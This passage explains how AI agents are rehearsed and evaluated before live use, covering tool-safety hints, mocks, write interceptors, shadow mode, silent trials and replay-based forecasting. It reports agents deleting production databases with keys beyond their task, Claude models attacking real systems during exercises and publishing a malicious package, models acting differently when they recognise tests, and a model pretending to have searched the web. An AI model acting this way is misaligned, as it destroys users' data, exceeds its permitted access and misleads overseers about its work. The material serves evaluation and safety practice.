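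Authors can also label their tools. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server offers tools and a host, the application that runs the agent, passes calls to them. The protocol has four yes-or-no hints, which Model Context Protocol (2026) explains on the project's blog:

| Hint | What it describes | If left blank |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | No |
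| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, so a host that follows them will treat an unlabelled `get_and_delete` as destructive. But if the tool's author has marked it read-only, perhaps because they thought mainly of the "get", a host that relies on the hint will run it without asking. Foreguard accepts a hint that makes a tool look more dangerous, but ignores `readOnlyHint` on a tool with "delete" in its name.

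When the protocol's developers first discussed the hints, one of its creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked how a host could use information it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, thought hosts should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The developers compromised by calling everything a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, hosts should never rely on an untrusted server's hints when deciding how to use a tool.

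Even an accurate read-only hint leaves out most of the effects described above. A database query that costs $120 and a tool that opens a private file both count as read-only, because neither changes its environment. A tool's danger also depends on what other tools the agent has. `search_emails` becomes much riskier if the agent can also send messages and reads text written by strangers. In March 2026 there were five open proposals for more hints or related features, including one from GitHub and OpenAI about trust and sensitive data.

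Most hosts make little use of the existing hints. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits and found that 32 had no approval step by default. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, used the hints to decide whether to ask for approval, and the code editor VS Code skipped its prompt for tools marked read-only. Qwen Code left that decision to a language model. In 39 of the 41, marking a tool destructive made no difference. When Yao and colleagues tested a `delete_note` tool labelled destructive, one application and four developer kits deleted the note without asking.

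### How often the labels are missing or wrong

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the hints of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry and found that 26.0% of the tools had none. The share was that low because a single publisher had contributed 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no hints. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints on only 325 of 1,856 tools, or 18%.

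Only 3.1% of the tools in the registry census were explicitly labelled destructive. Yao and colleagues used language models to read the code of 1,519 tools from 40 repositories and judged 319 of them (21%) destructive. The samples aren't directly comparable, since the census covers tools reachable over the internet, while the other sample covers source code and gives extra weight to popular projects. A tool with no hint also counts as destructive by default. Still, the gap suggests that a host that asks only about tools labelled destructive would miss most of the destructive ones.

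Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any tools, so their census can't show whether the labels are true. Yao and colleagues come closer by calculating what would happen if every host asked for approval unless a tool's author had marked it read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of pairings of a host with a destructive tool, the tool would still run without approval because its author had marked it as harmless. Including the destructive tools that their search had missed raises this to at least 10.6%. Some of these labels may be right, because language models judged which tools were destructive, and two human annotators thought the models had included a few reversible actions, such as renaming a project.

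Foreguard's developer compared its verdicts with tool authors' own labels on ten servers. Of the 98 tools, 63 had a label, in the form of a read-only hint, and Foreguard's verdicts matched 51 of these (81%). The other 12 tools were labelled as reads, but Foreguard classified them as writes. It never classified a labelled write as a read, which is encouraging, but the test can't detect cases where Foreguard and the tool's author were both wrong.

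Mislabelled tools matter more as agents go beyond looking things up and make changes. A study by Stein, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), found that tools that change outside systems grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers write tool descriptions that state any changes the tool makes, and that hosts isolate tools whose behaviour is uncertain.

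### Limiting the effects, and what it costs

Treating every unknown tool as a write is easy to introduce because only the host has to change. Yao and colleagues calculated that asking about every tool not marked as harmless would reduce the unapproved share from 60.7% to 5.4% in the 25 applications they studied. But users would also see far more needless prompts. Among tools that the search had flagged but that were not destructive, the share that triggered a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who approve dozens of harmless reads are likely to stop looking closely, and may then approve a destructive call such as `get_and_delete`.

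Read-only credentials don't depend on labels. If the agent connects to the database with an account that can only read, the database rejects the `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` deletion shown above. Someone has to set up the account and keep its permissions current, and the agent needs a second account, or a person, to commit the change. An overly restricted account can also break the preview. For example, Terraform needs permission to write a lock before it plans. In PostgreSQL, some functions run with their owner's permissions, so a read-only account may still be able to change data through them. Read-only access also doesn't prevent expensive queries, though some metered databases let the caller set a maximum charge.

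Limits on outbound connections reduce the risk that a read operation will disclose data. Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, because a hint can't guarantee that. A strict limit also stops the agent from reading online documentation or downloading packages. A list of permitted sites restores some of that access, but somebody has to maintain the list, and an agent can still disclose data to a site on it.

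A replica, such as the standby servers described earlier, keeps heavy queries away from the primary. A PostgreSQL standby also rejects changes to its tables, including those that a function could make despite a read-only account. The company has to pay for another server, and the replica may be a few seconds behind the primary, so a preview made there starts with a little state drift. A long query on the standby can also conflict with changes arriving from the primary, and PostgreSQL then has to cancel the query or delay the changes.

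## Staging environments, mocks and simulated services

An agent can try a file change on an overlay and a migration on a database branch, but it can't copy a bank's systems or recall an email. To rehearse such actions, it needs a substitute that accepts the same calls without doing the real work. A substitute is better even where the live service allows experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) mocks 281 tools from a production catalogue because live tools limit the number of requests, often have no separate test environment, and could change real customers' data.

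### What each substitute preserves

A staging environment is a separate copy of a company's own system where staff try changes first. An outside vendor may offer a test mode for its service. A payment company, for example, usually issues a second set of keys, and requests that use them move no money. Special card numbers produce particular results, such as a declined payment.

If a service has no test mode, developers can write a mock, perhaps a few lines of code that answer every refund request with "success". They can also record real requests and replies, then return the recorded reply when the same request comes again. Service virtualization goes further by using a program that imitates the service's interface and behaviour, so that a refund lowers the balance that the next call returns.

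| Substitute | Interface | Data | State | Timing | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging environment | The company's own software, if versions match | Invented, or an old copy | Remembers changes | Less traffic, often smaller machines | Often broader than in production |
| Vendor's test mode | The vendor's own | Invented | Usually remembers changes | May skip delays, such as a bank transfer | Separate test keys |
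| Hand-written mock | Only the calls somebody wrote | A few examples | Usually none | Instant | Usually accepts everything |
| Recorded traffic | Exact for the recorded calls | Real, but ageing | Only as it was during the recording | Can reproduce recorded delays | Those of the account used for the recording |
| Service virtualization | As much as somebody modelled | Generated or recorded | Remembers changes | Can imitate delays and failures | Only the rules somebody modelled |

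Differences in permissions between staging and production are easy to overlook. Developers often give themselves broad rights in staging, so an agent may rehearse an action there that its production account can't perform. A test mode that completes refunds immediately can also hide a mistake in a task that, in production, has to wait three days for the money to arrive.

### Intercepting an agent's writes

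An interceptor such as Foreguard runs an agent's reads for real but answers each write with an invented success instead of carrying it out, and the agent then continues with the task. Foreguard also logs what each write would have done and, for file changes, shows the lines that would differ from the current version. Someone can then review the log and have Foreguard replay the recorded writes for real. This method needs no copy of any system, and the reads return current data, but its weakness is that the replies to writes are invented.

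Suppose a shop's agent has to refund an $80 order. A colleague has already refunded $20 of it on the payment company's website, but the shop's database doesn't show this.

| Step | In the rehearsal | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the order: $80, paid | The same |
| 2 | It refunds $80. Invented reply: success, refund R1 | It tries to refund $80. The payment company refuses, because only $60 remains |
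| 3 | It looks up R1. Real reply: no such refund | It looks up earlier refunds and finds the $20 |
| 4 | It marks the order as refunded. Invented reply: success | It refunds the remaining $60 |
| 5 | It emails the customer that $80 is on its way | It emails the customer that $60 is on its way |

Only the agent's first step is the same as it would be in production. From the second step on, the agent is responding to a refund that could never have happened, so the log records a plan that makes sense only if the refund had gone through.

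The lookup in step 3 at least hints that something is wrong, although the agent might misread it and send the refund again. An interceptor could avoid the contradiction by storing R1 and answering the lookup itself, but the rehearsal would still be wrong about the $80, and the lookup would no longer hint at a problem.

If someone replayed the log, the payment company would refuse the $80 refund, and any later call containing the invented number R1 would also fail. A replay that continued after the refusal would still tell the customer to expect the money. By default, Foreguard asks a person to confirm each replayed write, so that person could stop the replay at that point.

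The risk grows with the number of writes. If each invented reply has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a task with ten writes has only a 60% chance of getting ten correct replies. Foreguard can instead pause at each write, run it once someone approves, and pass the real reply to the agent. That keeps the later steps accurate, but the refund will already have gone through when the approver first sees the email.

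### How substitutes fall out of step

A substitute that is accurate when written can be wrong a month later. If the payment company starts requiring a reason for every refund, an old mock will still accept requests without one. Recordings go out of date in the same way, and staging stops matching production when engineers make urgent fixes only to the live system.

Other mocks are wrong from the start, particularly if the agent writes them. Suppose an agent assumes that the payment service takes amounts in dollars, when it takes cents. The agent puts the same assumption in its code and its mock, so its test passes, and a customer owed $80 receives 80 cents. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents were more likely than others to add mocks when changing software, and warns that such tests may be less effective at checking real interactions.

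Developers can detect mismatches with contract tests, which specify what a reply must contain and run against both the substitute and the real service. Alchemy's agents tested the cloud emulator Floci in a similar way. A replay comparison sends recorded requests to the substitute and compares its replies with the recorded ones. It has to ignore details such as times and random identifiers, and it needs fresh recordings because an old mock's replies will match old recordings even if the real service has since changed.

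Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built mocks of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack for *ClawsBench* and checked them against requests and replies recorded from real accounts. They compared the fields in each reply, the types of value in those fields, and the changes each call caused. They found and fixed 11 recurring classes of bug in the mocks, and found and documented 65 quirks of the real services. They had built these mocks to be realistic, so a mock that somebody writes in an afternoon probably has more errors.

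Even these checks leave gaps. The Gmail mock had 62 endpoints, the addresses that accept different kinds of request, but only 33 recordings, so it can't have had one for each. Comparing types also wouldn't catch the mistake with dollars and cents, because 80 and 8,000 are both whole numbers. The Docs mock had nine extra routes for the agent's convenience, including one that lists files. Real requests to list files go to Drive, so an agent that rehearsed one on the Docs mock would get an error from the real Docs service.

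A simulated service needs to reproduce errors as carefully as successes, because wrongly rejecting or accepting a call changes what the agent does next. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that t
 documentation often omits implicit constraints and error handling. The researchers therefore used test accounts to collect examples from live services. People wrote valid calls, and a language model altered them to make them invalid, for instance by omitting a required field or combining contradictory settings. A model then wrote ordinary Python code to reproduce the replies. The code also tracks changes, so it can refuse to add an event to a calendar that doesn't exist. The researchers report highly accurate simulation for services that mainly carry out operations. The simulation would still miss any constraint that none of the test calls broke.

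OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different way to measure realism, which the company used before releasing the model. OpenAI took past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra redo the last turn, and used a language model to imitate the tools. That model could run code in a reconstructed workspace to work out its replies. When another model compared the new run with the original and had to pick the real one, it picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. This is a good result for realism, but a reply can look normal and still be wrong, like the invented refund in the example.

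### Mistaking a rehearsal for reality, and the reverse

An agent that receives simulated replies will normally report that it has done the work. A customer or colleague who reads its final message may then believe that a refund was issued when the interceptor never sent the request. Labelling every simulated reply as a dry run helps prevent this, but it also reveals to the model that its actions will have no real effect.

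The opposite mistake is more destructive. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, gives an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found credentials that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found a key in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds.

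The volume held production data. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete storage. Deleting the volume also erased its backups, and the newest remaining backup PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter whose bookings were missing.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only", without checking whether the two environments shared the volume. That account fits the events, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted.

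Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on some points. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, said Railway's keys could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed, but concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Railway also kept separate disaster backups and later recovered all the data. Its website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

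Working in staging did not protect PocketOS, because the agent's key also worked in production. The agent guessed that its action would affect only staging, which would have been true if the key had been limited to that environment.

The other case happened on 28 July 2026 and involved a preview tool. Prisma, a widely used program for managing databases, could compare a project's migrations with its intended schema using the command `prisma migrate diff`. To do so, it replayed the migrations on a scratch copy called a shadow database. Prisma's *About the shadow database* lists detecting potential data loss as one purpose of this copy. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt.

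Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, recounts an incident that a developer described on Reddit. The developer was reworking a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to its live database, with permission to run commands and fix problems. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database. Prisma then emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations.

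All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent stopped, told the developer that the database was destroyed, and said it was to blame. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

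Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment, but the command shows only that the agent supplied the wrong address. People can make the same mistake. On Railway's forum, azarapersi describes losing a healthy production database to the same command in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps describes the same loss, where the address came from a variable that pointed to production.

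Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that people supplied this address by hand because many hosting companies don't allow Prisma to create the scratch copy itself, as it normally did. Prisma 8 doesn't use a scratch copy and calculates migrations by comparing two descriptions of the schema, without connecting to anything. It also stores a marker of the current version in each database, and a migration won't run unless the marker matches the required one. Madden works on Prisma and is promoting the new version, but removing the scratch copy does prevent this particular mistake. The marker is less help in telling staging from production, since both may be at the same version.

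### When an agent ignores signs that a system is real

Four incidents at Anthropic suggest that a clear label is not enough to prevent such confusion. During security exercises, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

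In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that most Python software comes from, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed the replies from the model's tools, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

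Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. Adding signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificates, made the model more likely to write that the target might be real, but hardly changed what it did. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

The position of a warning also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder near points where the model had done harm, telling it to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next move, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A notice at the start of a long session may therefore be much less effective than one attached to each reply from a production system.

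Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, but a banner prohibiting access cut how often it acted against the site from 69% to 23%. So a "production" label may not stop an agent that thinks it has permission to be there.

These were cyberattack exercises without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The PocketOS incident shows that an agent can also misjudge its environment during routine work, though that agent had far less evidence to ignore.

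### Models that recognize tests

Models can also correctly recognize a test and behave differently because of it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, from its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had shown clear awareness in all three, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations. Anthropic reported significantly more awareness in Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, than in earlier models.

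OpenAI's measurements for GPT-6 Astra vary greatly with the setting:

| Setting | Model | Runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original work by OpenAI's staff | Several models | 0.76% |
| The same kind of work with simulated tools | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same kind of work with simulated tools | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
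| The same tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

Apollo, an outside evaluator, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Simulations of ordinary work seem to arouse much less suspicion than tests that tempt a model to misbehave, although the tests differed in other ways too. Even so, Astra showed signs of test awareness more than ten times as often in simulated work as the mixture of models had in the original work.

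Awareness doesn't explain every result. In the simulated work, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown awareness, the reduction was about 57%. The models may also have had awareness that they never wrote down, which this comparison can't rule out.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found severely harmful actions in 82% of that model's runs, 31% of Claude Opus 5's and 33% of Claude Mythos 5.1's. The two newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have behaved well on a real system, or they might have mistaken it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. The UK AI Security Institute faced the same uncertainty with Astra, which attacked outside targets in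 some simulated exercises while often considering that they might not be real.

If a company approves the calls recorded in a clean rehearsal and replays exactly those, the agent makes no new choices, so it doesn't matter whether it noticed the test. The main danger is then that an invented reply was wrong. If the company instead lets the agent redo the task by itself because the rehearsal was clean, the agent will respond to real replies, but it may make choices that it avoided when it suspected a test.

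## Shadow mode and parallel runs

In shadow mode, a new system receives live work that people or other software are already doing, and logs its decisions instead of acting on them. Live work can include situations that nobody thought to set up in a rehearsal. A parallel run also compares the new system with the old one. Both process each case, but only the old system's output is used, and somebody examines the differences.

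Shadow mode and parallel runs differ from a limited live release, in which the new system handles a small share of the cases for real. Engineers call this a canary release, or an A/B test when they split cases between two versions to compare them. A harmful decision reaches a customer in a limited release but is only logged in shadow mode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends starting with shadow mode, moving to a limited release, and allowing full use only after monitoring and rollback have been tested.

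### Parallel runs when replacing software

When GitHub rewrote the program that decides who can open which project, tests alone weren't enough, partly because errors in old data can make a program behave in ways nobody specified. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes a tool that runs both versions on real requests, in random order, and records any difference in their results or speed. The user always gets the old version's result, even if the new version crashes. Developers investigate the mismatches, fix the causes and repeat until none remain. The fault is usually in the new code, but sometimes in the old code or the data.

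GitHub later rewrote its issue search, which handles almost 160 million searches a day, and ran 1% of them through both the old and new systems in the background. The developers weren't sure at first what should count as a difference, but settled on comparing the number of results from searches run within about a second of each other. The number is easy to check, but two searches can each return ten issues and have none in common. The new search then went live in stages, beginning with GitHub's own staff and a few parts of the site.

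Parallel runs work best when outputs are easy to compare. Manrubia, a programmer who used Scientist on an email service, found one minor mismatch and could soon remove the old code. An agent's outputs are harder to compare, because two different replies to a customer may both be right.

### Running an agent beside employees

Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle complaints that its employees now answer. When a complaint arrives, software gives the agent a copy of the message and of the order as it stood at that moment. If the agent instead runs an hour later on current data, it may see the refund that an employee has already issued and repeat that decision.

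The agent's proposed refunds and emails go into a log that employees don't see, since seeing a proposal could influence what they do. The shop then has to match the agent's decisions with the employees'. An employee may refund $80 in two payments and the agent in one, so comparing the total refund and what the customer is told makes more sense than comparing individual actions.

Next, reviewers sort the disagreements. These are invented results for 1,000 complaints:

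| Result | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Same decision | 850 |
| Different decisions, both acceptable | 70 |
| Agent wrong | 40 |
| Employee wrong | 25 |
| Agent lacked information, such as a phone call nobody recorded | 15 |

The 85% agreement rate understates the agent's performance, because in 95 of the 150 disagreements its decision was acceptable or better than the employee's. But reviewing only the disagreements would miss cases where the agent and the employee made the same mistake. If reviewers checked 100 of the 850 matching decisions and found four that were wrong, there would probably be about 34 wrong decisions among the 850, nearly as many as the agent's 40 known errors.

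Agreement is a particularly poor measure if the agent learned from the employees' past decisions. Suppose employees get a yes-or-no decision right 90% of the time. An agent that is also right 90% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, will agree with them in 82% of cases. If an equally accurate agent copies all of their mistakes, it will agree with them in 100% of cases.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) uses the term "multiple paths problem" for cases where several actions are acceptable. The system it describes first logs how support staff work and trains an agent on those logs. The agent then proposes actions that staff accept or correct, and finally handles some of the work itself. Staff can accept a good action that they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so the acceptance rate avoids some false disagreements.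 However, the agent is no longer in shadow mode when staff review its proposals, and they may accept them without thinking. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that close agreement between users and a model can reflect overreliance.

Finally, the shop compares the results with a threshold for going live, which it should set before the run begins. Zero mismatches was a sensible target for GitHub's permissions code, but an agent that can make different but valid decisions will never reach it. The shop could instead require that no decisions be harmful and that, say, fewer than 2% be wrong.

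An agent that has passed the threshold needs testing again if the agent or its work changes. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that investigate IT faults, recommends returning an agent to shadow mode if unsupported actions increase or the monitoring data change. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises hospitals to consider validating an agent again after a change to its model, prompts or permissions.

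Shadow mode can also reveal problems in the existing process. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which recommends shadow mode for smaller companies, gives missing data and corrections that employees make without anyone noticing as examples. An agent that has no record of those corrections will look wrong until somebody writes them down.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Some of the best-documented uses of shadow mode are in medicine, where they are usually called silent trials. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On test images from the original collection, its AUROC was 0.90, meaning the model had a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery higher than one that didn't. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.50.

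From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients and hid its predictions from their doctors. On these patients' 523 kidneys, the model's AUROC fell to 0.50. At the chosen cut-off, it predicted surgery for every kidney.

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, since the new ones were younger. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was a change in image format from JPEG to PNG. Converting the new images to JPEG before the model read them raised the AUROC to about 0.85. No patient's treatment had depended on the faulty version. After retraining, the model reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys.

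Most of the recent evidence is less detailed. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of medical AI after its development, only 18 of which met the inclusion criteria. Several used silent trials or a similar stage, but their methods varied, and the review found no settled standard for running one. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a larger example at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital. Researchers stored predicted lengths of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months, then compared them with the actual stays.

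Hiding the predictions also makes them easier to score. If doctors see a warning and prevent the complication, the warning looks like a false alarm. A study that El Arab and colleagues reviewed showed that this can make a successful model appear to get worse. In a silent trial, the prediction can't affect the outcome.

### Decisions without consequences

The same separation is a weakness when a system chooses actions. The hospital learns a patient's length of stay whatever the model predicted. But if an agent proposes a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nobody learns how the patient would have responded to the agent's choice.

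*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's choices with doctors' prescriptions in 493 past admissions. The model's choices matched a set of prescribing rules more closely than the doctors' did. The study didn't measure patient outcomes, so it can't show that patients would have done better with the model's choices.

Car makers face the same limit. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in 2018, Tesla said hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing self-driving features in shadow mode. The features ran in the background without controlling the car, and Tesla compared their decisions with what drivers did. If the software would have braked earlier than the driver, this comparison can't show whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

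Live use produces real outcomes, but they can be hard to interpret. Tesla's *Article 39* reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile with its supervised self-driving system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla says these figures aren't causal estimates, because drivers choose when to turn the system on and the fleet-wide comparison doesn't adjust for weather, traffic or time of day.

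The problem grows when an agent takes several steps. Suppose a customer tells the shop that an $80 kettle has arrived broken, and the shadow agent sees the employee's record at each step:

| Step | Employee | Shadow agent's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a photo | Sends a replacement kettle |
| 2 | Sees in the photo that the lid is loose, and explains how to fit it | Explains how to fit the lid |
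| 3 | Closes the case after the customer says it works | Closes the case |

The agent agrees with the employee in two steps out of three. Acting alone, however, it would have sent an unnecessary kettle in the first step and never seen the photo, so the conversation in which it made its two good decisions would not have happened. The record also can't show whether the customer would have returned the spare kettle, kept both or complained about having to wait.

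The shop could stop each comparison at the first disagreement, but it would have little evidence about long cases. If the agent agrees with the employee 90% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, only 35% of ten-step cases will reach the end without a disagreement. A simulated customer could continue the conversation, but its reactions would be invented, like the refund replies in the earlier example.

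Researchers on automated driving have tried similar remedies. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) runs a virtual car on a real car's sensor data. If the virtual car changes lanes and the real one doesn't, the sensors are in the wrong place, so the method converts the data to the virtual car's position. Its key settings are how long each virtual car exists and how often a new one starts. *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* (Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues, 2017) proposes inferring what nearby drivers intended from what they did next, then simulating how they would have reacted to the software's driving. The result depends on how well the simulation predicts drivers' reactions to a situation they never faced.

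### Replaying past conversations before a release

AI companies can test an unreleased model on work that an older model has already done. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They take a past ChatGPT conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then labels any misbehaviour, and they use the results to forecast how the new model will behave after release. Once it is released, they repeat the measurement on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

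They replace only one reply per conversation, because the user's later messages respond to the older model's reply. Simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For disallowed content, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's tests using prompts that have caused trouble before.

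Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay did no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, so it is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the previous one, and a company can't know in advance whether it will.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

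For coding agents, the replay also needs simulated tools, as in OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra described earlier. Williams and colleagues developed their tool simulator on about 120,000 past runs by OpenAI employees. At first, a model trying to identify the real run picked the simulated one by mistake only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services.

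### What a clean record proves

Suppose the shop's agent makes 3,000 decisions in shadow mode and reviewers find none of them harmful. The true rate of harmful decisions could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n decisions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

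For 3,000 decisions, the bound is 0.1%. At 2,000 complaints a week, that would allow two harmful decisions every week.

The real uncertainty is often larger. If the 3,000 decisions came from 300 conversations, one misunderstanding could affect ten of them, so counting conversations is safer and gives a bound of 1%. If reviewers recognize only half of harmful decisions, the bound doubles. The calculation also applies only to cases like those in the trial, so a clean record from March is weak evidence of how the agent will perform during the Christmas rush.

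A team can also pass by repeating the test. An agent whose true rate of harmful decisions is 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 decisions without a harmful one. If the team restarts the count after each failure without fixing anything, the agent will probably pass within 14 attempts.

Detecting rare disasters takes far more data. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million. The chance is about 10%, and ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million conversations without a failure. They suggest including more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the uneven sample.

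### Estimating results from past decisions

A similar correction can estimate how a new agent would perform from the results of an old system's decisions. This is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that the old system would choose a given action in a given situation. The estimate is:

V = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of past cases. In case i, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the action the old system took and rᵢ is the result. The terms new(aᵢ | xᵢ) and old(aᵢ | xᵢ) are the probabilities that the new and old systems choose that action in that situation. A case counts for more if the old system rarely took that action, because it represents many similar cases where the old system chose something else.

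Suppose the shop's old software answered complaints about late parcels with either a voucher or an apology. It chose at random, but regular customers were more likely to get a voucher. The new agent would give everyone a voucher, and the shop wants to know how many customers would order again if it did.

| Customers | Complaints | Chance of a voucher | Received a voucher | Of those, ordered again |
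|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 500 | 80% | 400 | 320 |
| New | 500 | 20% | 100 | 30 |

Of the 500 customers who received vouchers, 350 (70%) ordered again. This rate is too optimistic because most of them were regulars, who reorder more often than new customers. Weighting corrects for this by dividing each group's repeat orders by its chance of receiving a voucher, which gives (320/0.8 + 30/0.2)/1,000, or 55%, the correct average of 80% for regulars and 30% for new customers.

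The method fails if the old system never took the action. If it had never given new customers a voucher, the formula would return 320/0.8/1,000, or 40%, as though none of those 500 people would order again. The error is more dangerous when the formula is counting harms. If the agent would delete customers' accounts and the old software never did, the formula would add no harm for those deletions.

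More logs from the same system won't fill these gaps. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) calls them "audit blind spots" and proposes a limited number of extra trials aimed at them. These trials improved the estimates in simple simulations and in a study based on recorded driving data. In a real shop, a trial of account deletion would delete a customer's account unless it ran on a copy of the system.

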